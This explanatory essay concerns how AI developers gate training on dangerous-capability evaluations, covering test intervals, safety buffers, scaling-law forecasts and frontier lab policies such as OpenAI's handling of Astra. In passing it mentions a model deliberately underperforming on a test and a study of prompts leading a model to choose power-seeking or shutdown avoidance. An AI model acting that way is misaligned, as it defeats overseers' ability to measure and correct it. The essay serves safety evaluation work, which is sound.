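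Google DeepMind's version 3.0 likewise calls for a new risk assessment when a model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. These rules are more sensible than a compute multiple in one respect, because they depend on what the model can do. But someone has to test a model to discover that it has improved. Google DeepMind uses automated benchmarks for this, which it may run when a stage of training ends, so in practice the interval between tests has become a training stage, which could be a small step or a very large one.

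Of the policies METR compares, only Anthropic's and Naver's have passages on timing that tie evaluation to a specific multiple of compute or performance. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, required a comprehensive assessment after a 4x increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic explained that it set a time limit for these improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect. Naver, a South Korean internet company, planned to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. Microsoft's policy combines tests during and after pretraining with a check at least every six months.

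Evaluating models at set calendar intervals catches progress that a compute count would miss, but capabilities grow more between evaluations when progress speeds up. The AI Security Institute's earlier estimate was that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete grows 1.7-fold in six months, and its later estimate was 2.4-fold.

It is probably best to use several triggers and test at whichever comes first. A developer might run a quick automated suite at each doubling of effective compute, every three months, and whenever the model gets a new tool. The EU code's list of trigger points would allow this mix.

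### The parts of a gate

The interval sets when to test. To determine what to do with the result, a gate needs a measure, an alert level, a capability threshold, a required action and a decision-maker. The table gives an invented example for cyber attack skills beside the corresponding parts of OpenAI's framework.

| Part | Invented example | OpenAI's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Score out of 100 on a fixed set of attack tasks | Automated tests, with slower expert studies to check them |
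| Alert level | 50 | "Indicative thresholds" set in advance for the automated tests |
| Capability threshold | 80 | High or Critical capability, defined in words |
| Required action | Stop training at 50 and add safeguards before going on | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
| Decision-maker | A named person outside the training team | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |

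OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model could help somebody do. Its High level for cybersecurity, for example, covers a model that can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. No single test score corresponds exactly to that description, so the automated tests measure related abilities and the advisory group interprets the results. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation.

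Some developers have used numbers instead. Magic, a company that builds coding models, said that scoring above 50% on a public set of programming problems would trigger its commitment to a full system of dangerous-capability tests. xAI required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions before deployment. That limit concerns a safeguard rather than a capability, since a model that refuses may still know the answer. Microsoft defends thresholds written in words as more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. The advantage of a numerical limit is that an outsider can check whether the developer kept to it. But a programming score measures the risk of harm only indirectly, so a model might cross the threshold while the danger is still distant, or become dangerous before crossing it.

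A reasonable compromise is to define the threshold in words and the alert level as a number. Defining the threshold in words keeps attention on the actual danger. Reaching the number triggers a discussion, and because it is set in advance, nobody can choose the trigger after seeing the results. OpenAI's framework roughly follows this approach, though the company bases its final finding on a judgement of all the evidence. This discretion is useful when a test turns out to be broken, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure explain away a bad result, so it matters who decides. At OpenAI, leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

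The measure also has to respond in time. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical ability in AI self-improvement is that a model makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By the time anyone could confirm this, the model would have been over the threshold for months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. It also gives a leading one, an agent that does research better than human scientists, and only that one is much use for a gate.

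The required action should include what happens while people are deciding, since training can otherwise move ahead before a slow investigation finishes. The simplest rule is that once the alert level is crossed, the next step can't begin until the decision-maker has written down a reason to take it.

### How large the safety buffer must be

The safety buffer is the distance between the alert level and the capability threshold. It has to be large enough that a model just below the alert level cannot pass the threshold before the next test. Let T be the threshold, g the most the score can grow with each doubling of effective compute, and r the size of the step. A step of size r contains log₂ r doublings. Let e be the measurement error and d the elicitation gap, the number of points that better prompting or tools could add to the score. The alert level is then

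A = T − g · log₂ r − e − d.

Suppose the threshold is 80, the score grows by up to 12 points per doubling, the measurement error is 8 and the elicitation gap is 10. A 4x step contains two doublings, so the alert level is

80 − 24 − 8 − 10 = 38.

A 2x step contains one, and the alert level is

80 − 12 − 8 − 10 = 50.

For a 6x step it would be about 31. We can check the first figure with a model that scores 37. Its real ability might correspond to a score of 37 + 8 + 10 = 55, and a 4x step could raise that to 79, just under the threshold.

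Testing twice as often therefore lets the developer train to a score of 50, rather than 38, before having to stop. Even an impatient developer might accept this practical argument for small steps, although each test takes time and money.

The formula can also give the largest step that is safe from a score s:

r = 2^((T − e − d − s)/g).

| Score now | Largest step |
|---|---|
| 38 | 4x |
| 44 | 2.8x |
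| 50 | 2x |
| 56 | 1.4x |
| 62 | none |

The developer takes smaller steps as the margin shrinks, as a reactor operator does when approaching criticality. Suppose a model scores 20 and the developer never takes steps larger than 4x. If the score grows at the maximum rate of 12 points per doubling, the next result is 44. A developer on a fixed 4x schedule would have to stop there, because 44 is above 38, the limit for a 4x step. A developer on a flexible schedule could still take a 2x step, which would raise the score to 56 at the same rate. At 62, the uncertainty in the score alone could put the model at the threshold, and no further training is safe without stronger safeguards.

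The subtraction is cautious because it assumes that everything goes wrong together. If a model scores 38 and that score is exactly right, a 4x step takes it to 62 at most, so the developer has stopped 18 points too early. Subtracting the elicitation gap in full is still safer, because the gap always makes the score understate ability. Statisticians often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which would shrink the 8 and the 10 from 18 points to about 13, but that method suits errors that are as likely to be too high as too low.

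The growth rate is the figure most likely to be wrong. If the score rises by 20 points per doubling instead of 12, a model that scores 37 but has a real ability of 55 would reach 95 after a 4x step, 15 points over the threshold. With 2x steps, a model that scores 49 could have a real ability of 67 and would reach 87, 7 points over. Both buffers fail, but the smaller step overshoots by less and lets evaluators detect the faster growth sooner.

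Developers describe their margins less precisely than this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, says the company applies "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. As an example, it says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it.

### Ruling out an ability and demonstrating it

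One success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only reflect poor elicitation. To rule out a dangerous ability, evaluators usually identify a skill that the ability requires and show that the model lacks that skill. If a model can't find flaws in poorly protected software, it presumably can't find them in well-protected software. But a model that finds the easier flaws may still be unable to find the harder ones. OpenAI likewise says that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has.

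For example, suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability. They test it for a required skill. A model with the ability passes the test 90% of the time (it sometimes fails because of poor elicitation), and a model without the ability passes 40% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 36%.

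If it fails, the chance drops to 4%. The failure is strong but not conclusive evidence against the ability, while the pass leaves the question open. Many real results will also neither rule out nor demonstrate the ability, so evaluators have to decide in advance what happens at a gate after such a result.

Anthropic's 2025 policy placed the burden of proof on showing that a model lacked a dangerous ability. It set two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. CBRN-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them. CBRN-4 was the ability to substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. To rule out either one, Anthropic had to show that its researchers couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources to estimate what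 a realistic attacker might manage. The researchers also had to test versions without the safety training that might hide an ability. Under a rule like this, a model shouldn't pass just because testers made a weak attempt to elicit the ability.

OpenAI's High and Critical levels make a similar distinction by severity. For biological and chemical weapons, High means that a model meaningfully helps novices create known threats. Critical means that it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that it can carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human help. In cyber security, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general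 goal.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cyber security as a precaution. A more serious case came on 7 August, when the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The assessment was preliminary and OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), but it paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI said it now believed the model met the Critical threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

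The two announcements were 25 days apart. If OpenAI had waited for a positive finding before acting, a model with Critical ability would have spent those weeks under controls meant for weaker models. One case can't show how often such precautions are necessary, and a company that treats every uncertain result as positive will sometimes delay a harmless model. But a needless delay does less harm than a stolen model or a successful attack, because it can end as soon as better evidence arrives, while they can't be undone.

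OpenAI had not fully worked out the required action at this gate beforehand. Its 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so the company had set the threshold before it had written the standard. Help Net Security reported that by 19 August 2026 some training and evaluation of Astra met the stricter security requirements and could continue, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with protections against harmful cyber activity that its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly strengthened. Engineers who have to invent safeguards while a finished model is on hold are under more pressure than those who wrote the requirements a year earlier.

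Astra also reached the top of the scale. The governance framework had three tiers for cyber attack skills, and its description of the third is almost word for word the definition of Critical. A model in the top tier can keep improving, but there is no higher threshold below which to set an alert level. The EU code addresses this problem by requiring developers to define, for each risk, at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A tier beyond Critical might be based on how quickly a model can attack, or how many targets it can attack at once.

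### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how a model moves from research to internal use and then to external release. The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model needs a safety review before it can advance.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests models in isolated environments without live internet access. It relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet be confident that a model will behave as intended. In the internal stage, employees use the model for practical work, and external release then makes it available more broadly. As access widens, isolation offers less protection, so OpenAI relies increasingly on the model's alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system. Reviewers at each gate have to judge whether the combined protections are enough for that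 model at that level of access.

The evidence reviewers need depends on the step. To keep a model in a sealed environment, it may be enough to show that the environment will contain it. Before employees connect the model to real systems, reviewers also need evidence about its inclinations, because it will have new opportunities to do harm. A model with the same cyber score at both reviews could reasonably pass the first and fail the second.

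The sequence has stopped at least one model. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI is less clear about who makes each decision. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the findings, with oversight from a board committee, but this description doesn't specify which reviews always go to that group.

The move from research to internal use is a very large step. Employees can give the model access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code repositories and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy. The model also gets more users and more varied, probably longer tasks. If it then does something unexpected, the reviewers will have trouble telling which change caused it, like the evaluators who added a browser and a new checkpoint together. Dividing the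 stage into smaller steps can make the cause easier to find. For example, a few employees might first use the model with read-only access to some of the code, then let it make changes there, and only later connect it to the internet.

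## Predicting the next result before taking the step

Evaluators can set a sensible safety buffer only if they can predict how much a score will rise in the next step. They fit a curve to results from smaller or earlier models, extend it to the next step, and record a prediction interval, a range that should contain the result with a stated probability. Then they take the step and compare the result with the interval.

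Suppose the curve predicts a score of 45 on a cyber test, and earlier forecasts of the same kind typically missed by about 8 points. If the misses follow a normal distribution, the 90% interval is 45 ± 1.64 × 8, or about 32 to 58. The evaluators can add 10 points to the upper end for imperfect elicitation and still be 12 points below the capability threshold of 80, so they take the step. A score of 50 would give them some reason to trust the curve again, but a 65 would mean they had misunderstood something about the model or the test, even though it is below the threshold.

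Evaluators need a prediction before the step because they use it to decide whether to take the step, and because anyone who has already seen the result can find a curve that passes through it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted two different formulas to the scores of language models during reinforcement learning. Both fitted very closely (R² averaged above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit), and they could be told apart only when training continued. One run then kept climbing and the other levelled off, so each formula was right for one run. An evaluator who chose the formula after seeing these results could have claimed two correct predictions. Evaluators should therefore record the formula, the data and the interval, with a date, before the step begins.

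### Predicting a model's loss

The best-established forecasts concern loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or word fragment). If a model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so lower is better. Loss falls as training compute grows, along a curve close to

L(C) = E + aC^(−b).

C is the compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every word another person will write. The other term is the part of the loss that training can remove, where a sets its size and b sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. At b = 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies this part by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79.

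Suppose three small runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, end with losses of 2.20, 1.99 and 1.83. The drops are 0.21 and 0.16, so the second is 0.76 times the first. If the next four drops keep shrinking at this rate, a run with 10,000 times the compute of the largest will have a loss of 1.49. But these losses come from a curve with E = 1.2, a = 1 and b = 0.1, rounded to two decimal places, and that curve gives 1.45. Rounding alone moved the forecast by 0.04. Evaluators need precise measurements and more than three runs to extrapolate this far.

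OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast over about this distance. The company fitted the formula to runs with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4 and predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of in-house code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the main run started, without using any of that run's results. The report calls the prediction highly accurate but gives no figure for the error. The small runs used the same training methods as GPT-4, so the forecast's success doesn't show how well such forecasts work when a developer changes its methods between steps.

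### From loss to task scores

At a gate, evaluators need to know what a model can do, and its loss doesn't measure that directly. Two-stage methods first predict loss from compute, then predict the task score from loss, using earlier models whose loss and score are both known. *Retrospective on GPT 4 predictions after the release of GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews an outsider's forecast that used this approach. The forecaster expected GPT-4 to score 79.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and OpenAI reported 86.4%. The forecast was 7 points too low, which means GPT-4 made about a third fewer mistakes than predicted.

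The second stage is difficult partly because a small change in loss can cause a large change in score. To write a correct answer of 20 tokens, a model has to get every token right, so its chance of success is the product of 20 probabilities. If the loss on each token is ℓ, the chance is e^(−20ℓ).

| Loss per token | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005% |
| 0.25 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 14% |
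| 0.05 | 37% |

Halving the loss from 0.5 to 0.25 makes success about 150 times as likely, but a test with a few dozen questions would probably show no successes at either loss. Halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the success rate by 23 percentage points. This is one reason an ability can seem to appear suddenly.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) combines this reasoning with a scaling law. For a model of size N, the chance of success becomes

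P = exp(−cN^(−α)),

where c and α are constants to be fitted. The derivation assumes that the loss on the answer's tokens can fall to zero, that all the tokens improve at the same rate, and that one wording of the correct answer dominates. These assumptions suit a short sum better than a cyber attack, which can succeed in many ways.

To fit such a curve, evaluators have to measure success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero, which they can do by letting the model try until it succeeds. Suppose a small model succeeds once in about 160,000 attempts and a model ten times larger once in about 400. The natural logarithms of these rates are about −12 and −6, so the tenfold increase in size halved the logarithm. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the next two models will succeed about 5% and 22% of the time. Evaluators might need more than a million attempts to measure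 the smallest model's rate well, and they also need a program that can check the answers.

OpenAI used a very similar formula to predict how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The company left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. OpenAI says the predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The formula covered only problems that every small model had solved at least once, so it could not forecast an ability that the small models lacked completely. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, larger models had been doing worse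 than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Evaluators can also look for an ability early by fine-tuning small models on examples of the task. This may raise scores that stay at zero with prompting alone, giving evaluators a trend to extrapolate. They must then estimate how much of the improvement came from the fine-tuning, because a larger model that hasn't been fine-tuned could be further from the ability than the trend implies.

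### Using other developers' models

Few evaluators can afford to train a series of models to make a forecast. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used 77 public models from 21 families. Some families get more ability from the same compute than others, so compute is a poor scale for comparing models across families. From the models' scores on standard benchmarks, the researchers extracted three underlying measures that accounted for about 97% of the variation in those scores. One of them, roughly a model's general ability, accounted for nearly 80% alone. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these measures to the score they wanted to predict.

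"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted a curve to the results of 47 weaker models and used it to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, which other researchers had described as emergent. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute. The team also published its formulas in May 2024, checked them about four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and reports that they still predicted well. In a separate test with only a handful of results, the team predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from the scores of much weaker models.

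Developers can't use this method alone to predict the results of their next training run, because it requires the new model's benchmark scores. It is better suited to a step from harmless tasks to dangerous ones. Evaluators can run ordinary benchmarks on a new checkpoint, use the scores to predict its result on a cyber test, and only then run the cyber test. The method also requires data from fairly few models. In one analysis by Ruan and colleagues, 12 well-chosen models gave about the same accuracy as all 47. The main risk is that a model trained specially for hacking could score much higher on the cyber test than its general benchmarks suggest.

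### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning

Developers have been rapidly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning they do, and forecasts of its results do not reach nearly as far as forecasts of loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, predict the score R with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

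Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B is the steepness of the rise. Suppose the score starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), and B is 1. The score is then 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 53% after 50,000 and 56% after 100,000.

In their largest test, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the scores followed it closely up to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000. Across three repeat runs, the estimated ceiling stayed within about 2 percentage points of the same value. These are good results, but the forecasts reach only two or three times the compute used for fitting, compared with 1,000 or 10,000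 times for GPT-4. They also depend on a stable training method, and some methods the team tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, but a safety evaluator often wants to predict an ability that the developer did not train for. Cheng and colleagues tried this harder case. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on mathematics in one run and on mathematics and coding in another. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all the benchmarks, but less so for coding and planning.

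Their second formula was a straight line against the logarithm of compute. It has no ceiling, so its predictions were too high once the mixed run levelled off. Overestimating a dangerous ability is safer than underestimating it, so when both formulas fit the data, a cautious evaluator can use the one that gives the higher forecast.

After Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, the model succeeded less often on a single attempt at problems in a benchmark called BoxNet, but solved more of them at least once in 1,024 attempts. At a gate based on single attempts, evaluators would have concluded that the model had become weaker. More often, especially in mathematics, the reverse happened, and single attempts improved while the share of problems solved in 1,024 attempts fell. If an attacker could run the model thousands of times, evaluators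 need a separate forecast for repeated attempts.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute. These laws help developers plan a training run more than they help evaluators predict what the trained model will be able to do. The paper also discusses earlier researchers who found the scores of individual reinforcement learning agents hard to predict because they did not rise smoothly. Those researchers proposed measuring an agent by the least training compute needed to match its score.

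### Predicting rare behaviour

A test of ordinary size will usually miss behaviour that is rare but almost certain to appear in wide use. If a model gives one dangerous response per million queries on average, 10,000 test queries have about a 1% chance of producing one, while ten million user queries have about a 99.995% chance.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each query by estimating the probability p that it produces the behaviour. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, p for that request is 0.1%, although a single test would most likely show a refusal. The paper then focuses on the queries with the highest p. As the number of queries n grows, −ln p for the highest-p query shrinks roughly as a power of n.

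Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a p of 0.005% and the worst in a thousand has 0.09%. The values of −ln p are about 10 and 7, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by 0.7. If the pattern continues, −ln p will be 4.9 for ten thousand queries and 2.4 for a million, giving probabilities of 0.7% and 9%. The evaluators have forecast a serious weakness from queries with probabilities no higher than 0.09%.

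In the main experiments, the team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models on instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From at most 1,000 queries, the team predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

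The average miss was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. To save computation, most of these experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words.

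Jones and colleagues also tested whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On multiple-choice questions, the average error in predicting the highest probability of such a choice was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when no prompt in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, because the test has not already exposed the problem.

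The method's most serious limitation at a gate is that it gives no intervals around its forecasts. It fits a line to only the ten highest values, so a different random set of test queries can change the forecast substantially. It also assumes that later queries will resemble the tested ones, but attackers change their approach when one fails.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a probability instead of a single forecast. If F is the share of queries whose risk is at or below a limit, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the limit is 1 − Fⁿ. For instance, if one query in 2,000 exceeds the limit, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 5,400 new queries will. The experiment split 7,725 queries (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each) into about 2,300 for evaluation and 5,400 to represent later use. It therefore extrapolated to a set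 only a little more than twice as large, and the method still assumes that new queries resemble the old ones.

### Predicting the performance of agents

Agents' scores are harder to forecast because they also depend on the software around the model. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on 38 language models. Each method starts from a model's training compute or its release date. Two predict the benchmark score directly, and the others first estimate general ability, either from benchmark results or Elo ratings based on which model's answers people prefer. The researchers fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones. The table gives the typical error for the best models of their time, on a scale where 0.1 is 10 percentage points.

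| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through Elo ratings | Through benchmark results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

An error of 0.082 is small enough for an interval like the one from 32 to 58, but not for a much narrower one. The figure comes from question-and-answer benchmarks, and some of the test periods were only about two months long, so it may well understate the error for agents over a year.

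The team then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast three agent benchmarks. For January 2026, it predicted that agents would solve 87% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with the best available elicitation and 54% with a simple set-up. For Cybench, a set of cyber security tasks, the forecasts were 66% and 55%. Elicitation had already made a large difference on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the team's simple software and 62% with the best public software. Evaluators making a forecast at a gate therefore have to state how hard they will try to elicit the ability, or they can't tell whether a surprising result came from the model or from their own effort.

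Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval this wide may be realistic, but evaluators can't use it to decide whether next month's step is safe. The forecasts might also be too cautious, as the researchers say, because they relied mostly on models from before developers began training models to reason at length.

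### Scoring the forecaster

Evaluators can judge how far to trust the next interval by checking how the earlier ones performed. The simplest check is coverage, the share of results that fell inside their intervals, which should be about 90% for 90% intervals. But a short record can mislead. A forecaster whose 90% intervals are accurate will still miss three or more results out of ten about 7% of the time, and one whose intervals contain only 60% of results will capture at least nine out of ten about 5% of the time.

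Coverage alone also rewards vagueness, since a forecast of "between 0 and 100" is always right. Statisticians avoid this with an interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. For an interval from l to u that should contain the result with probability 1 − α, the score is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the result outside the interval).

A lower score is better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each point by which the result falls outside the interval adds 20 to the score. Suppose one forecaster gives an interval of 40 to 50 and another gives 30 to 60. If the result is 47, the first scores 10 and the second scores 30. If it is 55, the first scores 110 and the second still scores 30. The narrow interval is worth the risk only if the forecaster is usually right.

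This score treats a dangerous ability that is 5 points stronger than predicted the same as one that is 5 points weaker. Evaluators should therefore also count how often results exceed the interval, which should happen about 5% of the time for a 90% interval with equal tails. If they forecast twenty scores at one gate, they should expect about two to fall outside these intervals by chance. They have to decide beforehand how many misses, or how large a miss, will delay the next step.

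A result outside the predicted interval is a reason to hold, even when it is low and seems reassuring. If the interval is 32 to 58 and the model scores 20, the model may be weaker than expected, but it may also have had a broken tool or poor prompts, refused some of the tasks, or deliberately done badly. And if the curve was wrong in either direction, evaluators can't use it to justify the next step.

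If a model scores 20 when the predicted score was 45, the evaluators should pause, check the test and repeat it with better elicitation. If the low score stands, they can fit a new curve with a wider interval. Until they can explain the low score, they should plan from 45. With the growth rate and margins used earlier to size the safety buffer, the largest safe step is about 2.7x from 45 and about 11x from 20, so a broken tool could lead the developer to take a step about four times too large.

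## Judging how far predictions can be trusted for learned systems

Developers can often predict a model's loss before training it, but an ability can stay close to zero while loss falls steadily, then rise within a single step. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether these jumps are real or result from how testers score the results.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one example, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have led to the prediction that the 13-billion-parameter model would fail too.

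Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates the apparent jump in ability. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, the models improved smoothly. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

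In the 20-token answer from the loss forecasts, if errors are independent, an accuracy of 80% per token gives a 1% chance that the whole answer is correct, 90% gives 12% and 95% gives 36%. Evaluators who record accuracy per token see steady progress that they can extrapolate, while those who record only correct answers see almost nothing and then a sharp rise.

This is good advice for choosing a measure, but it isn't enough for dangerous abilities, because often only complete success does harm. The attack on the simulated corporate network needs 32 successive moves. A model that gets each move right 80% of the time completes the attack in about 0.08% of attempts, compared with 3.4% at 90% per move and 19% at 95%. If evaluators forecast 90% per move and the model achieves 95%, their error on the smooth measure is small, but the attack succeeds almost six times as often as they expected.

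The smooth measure can also miss the change that matters. Suppose the model still gets each move right 80% of the time on the first try, but has learned to notice a failure and try once more. It now completes each move 96% of the time, and its chance of finishing the attack rises from 0.08% to 27%. An evaluator tracking only first-try accuracy would record no progress.

A sudden jump in harm can be real even if the underlying abilities improve smoothly. Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that evaluators can sometimes anticipate an ability if they choose the right measure. But they have to choose it beforehand, and for some abilities, such as coming up with a new attack, it's not obvious what partial credit would mean.

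### Whether test scores follow scaling laws

Schaeffer and other colleagues later asked why test scores had been so much harder to predict than loss. Their explanation for multiple-choice tests, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), is that loss depends only on the probability a model assigns to the right answer, but the score also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong ones.

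Two models can have the same loss on the right answer to a multiple-choice question, yet only one may answer correctly. Suppose both give the right option a probability of 34%. A model that gives each of the three wrong options 22% answers correctly, but one that gives a single wrong option 36% does not. To predict scores, evaluators would have to predict how probability moves among the wrong options as models grow, which scaling laws for loss don't cover. A study of five model families and twelve benchmarks found that each step in calculating the score from the loss weakened the connection with compute.

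Downstream scaling laws predict task scores instead of loss. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho counted how often these laws work in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), which reanalysed existing results and found predictable scaling in 39% of cases. In the other cases, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on a different body of text, could also change the pattern.

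If a gate depends on three tests and each has a 39% chance of being predictable, the chance that all three are predictable is about 6%, assuming they are independent. The models in such studies are much smaller than the ones evaluators now worry about, so the 39% figure could be higher or lower for a frontier model on a cyber test. But evaluators shouldn't assume that a test's results will extrapolate until they have done so a few times.

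Average performance over many tasks tends to be easier to predict than performance on a single task, as Cheng and colleagues found during reinforcement learning, because prediction errors on individual tasks partly cancel out. That helps a developer judge whether a run is going well. It helps much less at a gate for cyber attack skills, where unexpected ability on one task may be the whole danger.

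### What OpenAI's losses show

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity (also called loss) of models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI code kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, matches these values with abilities that appeared along the way. The table also converts the values into the probability a model typically gives the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

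| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Strong cyber security and mathematics |
| Model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Important new results |
| Expected later | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

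Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also says it was not clear beforehand that the earlier abilities would appear at the values they did. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale.

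The table therefore describes the past, and an evaluator can't use it to decide what to test for next. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is also very hard to disprove, since any impressive new ability would seem to confirm it. thezvi also asks how much of the match is causal and how much is coincidence, because nearly everything about these models has been improving at once.

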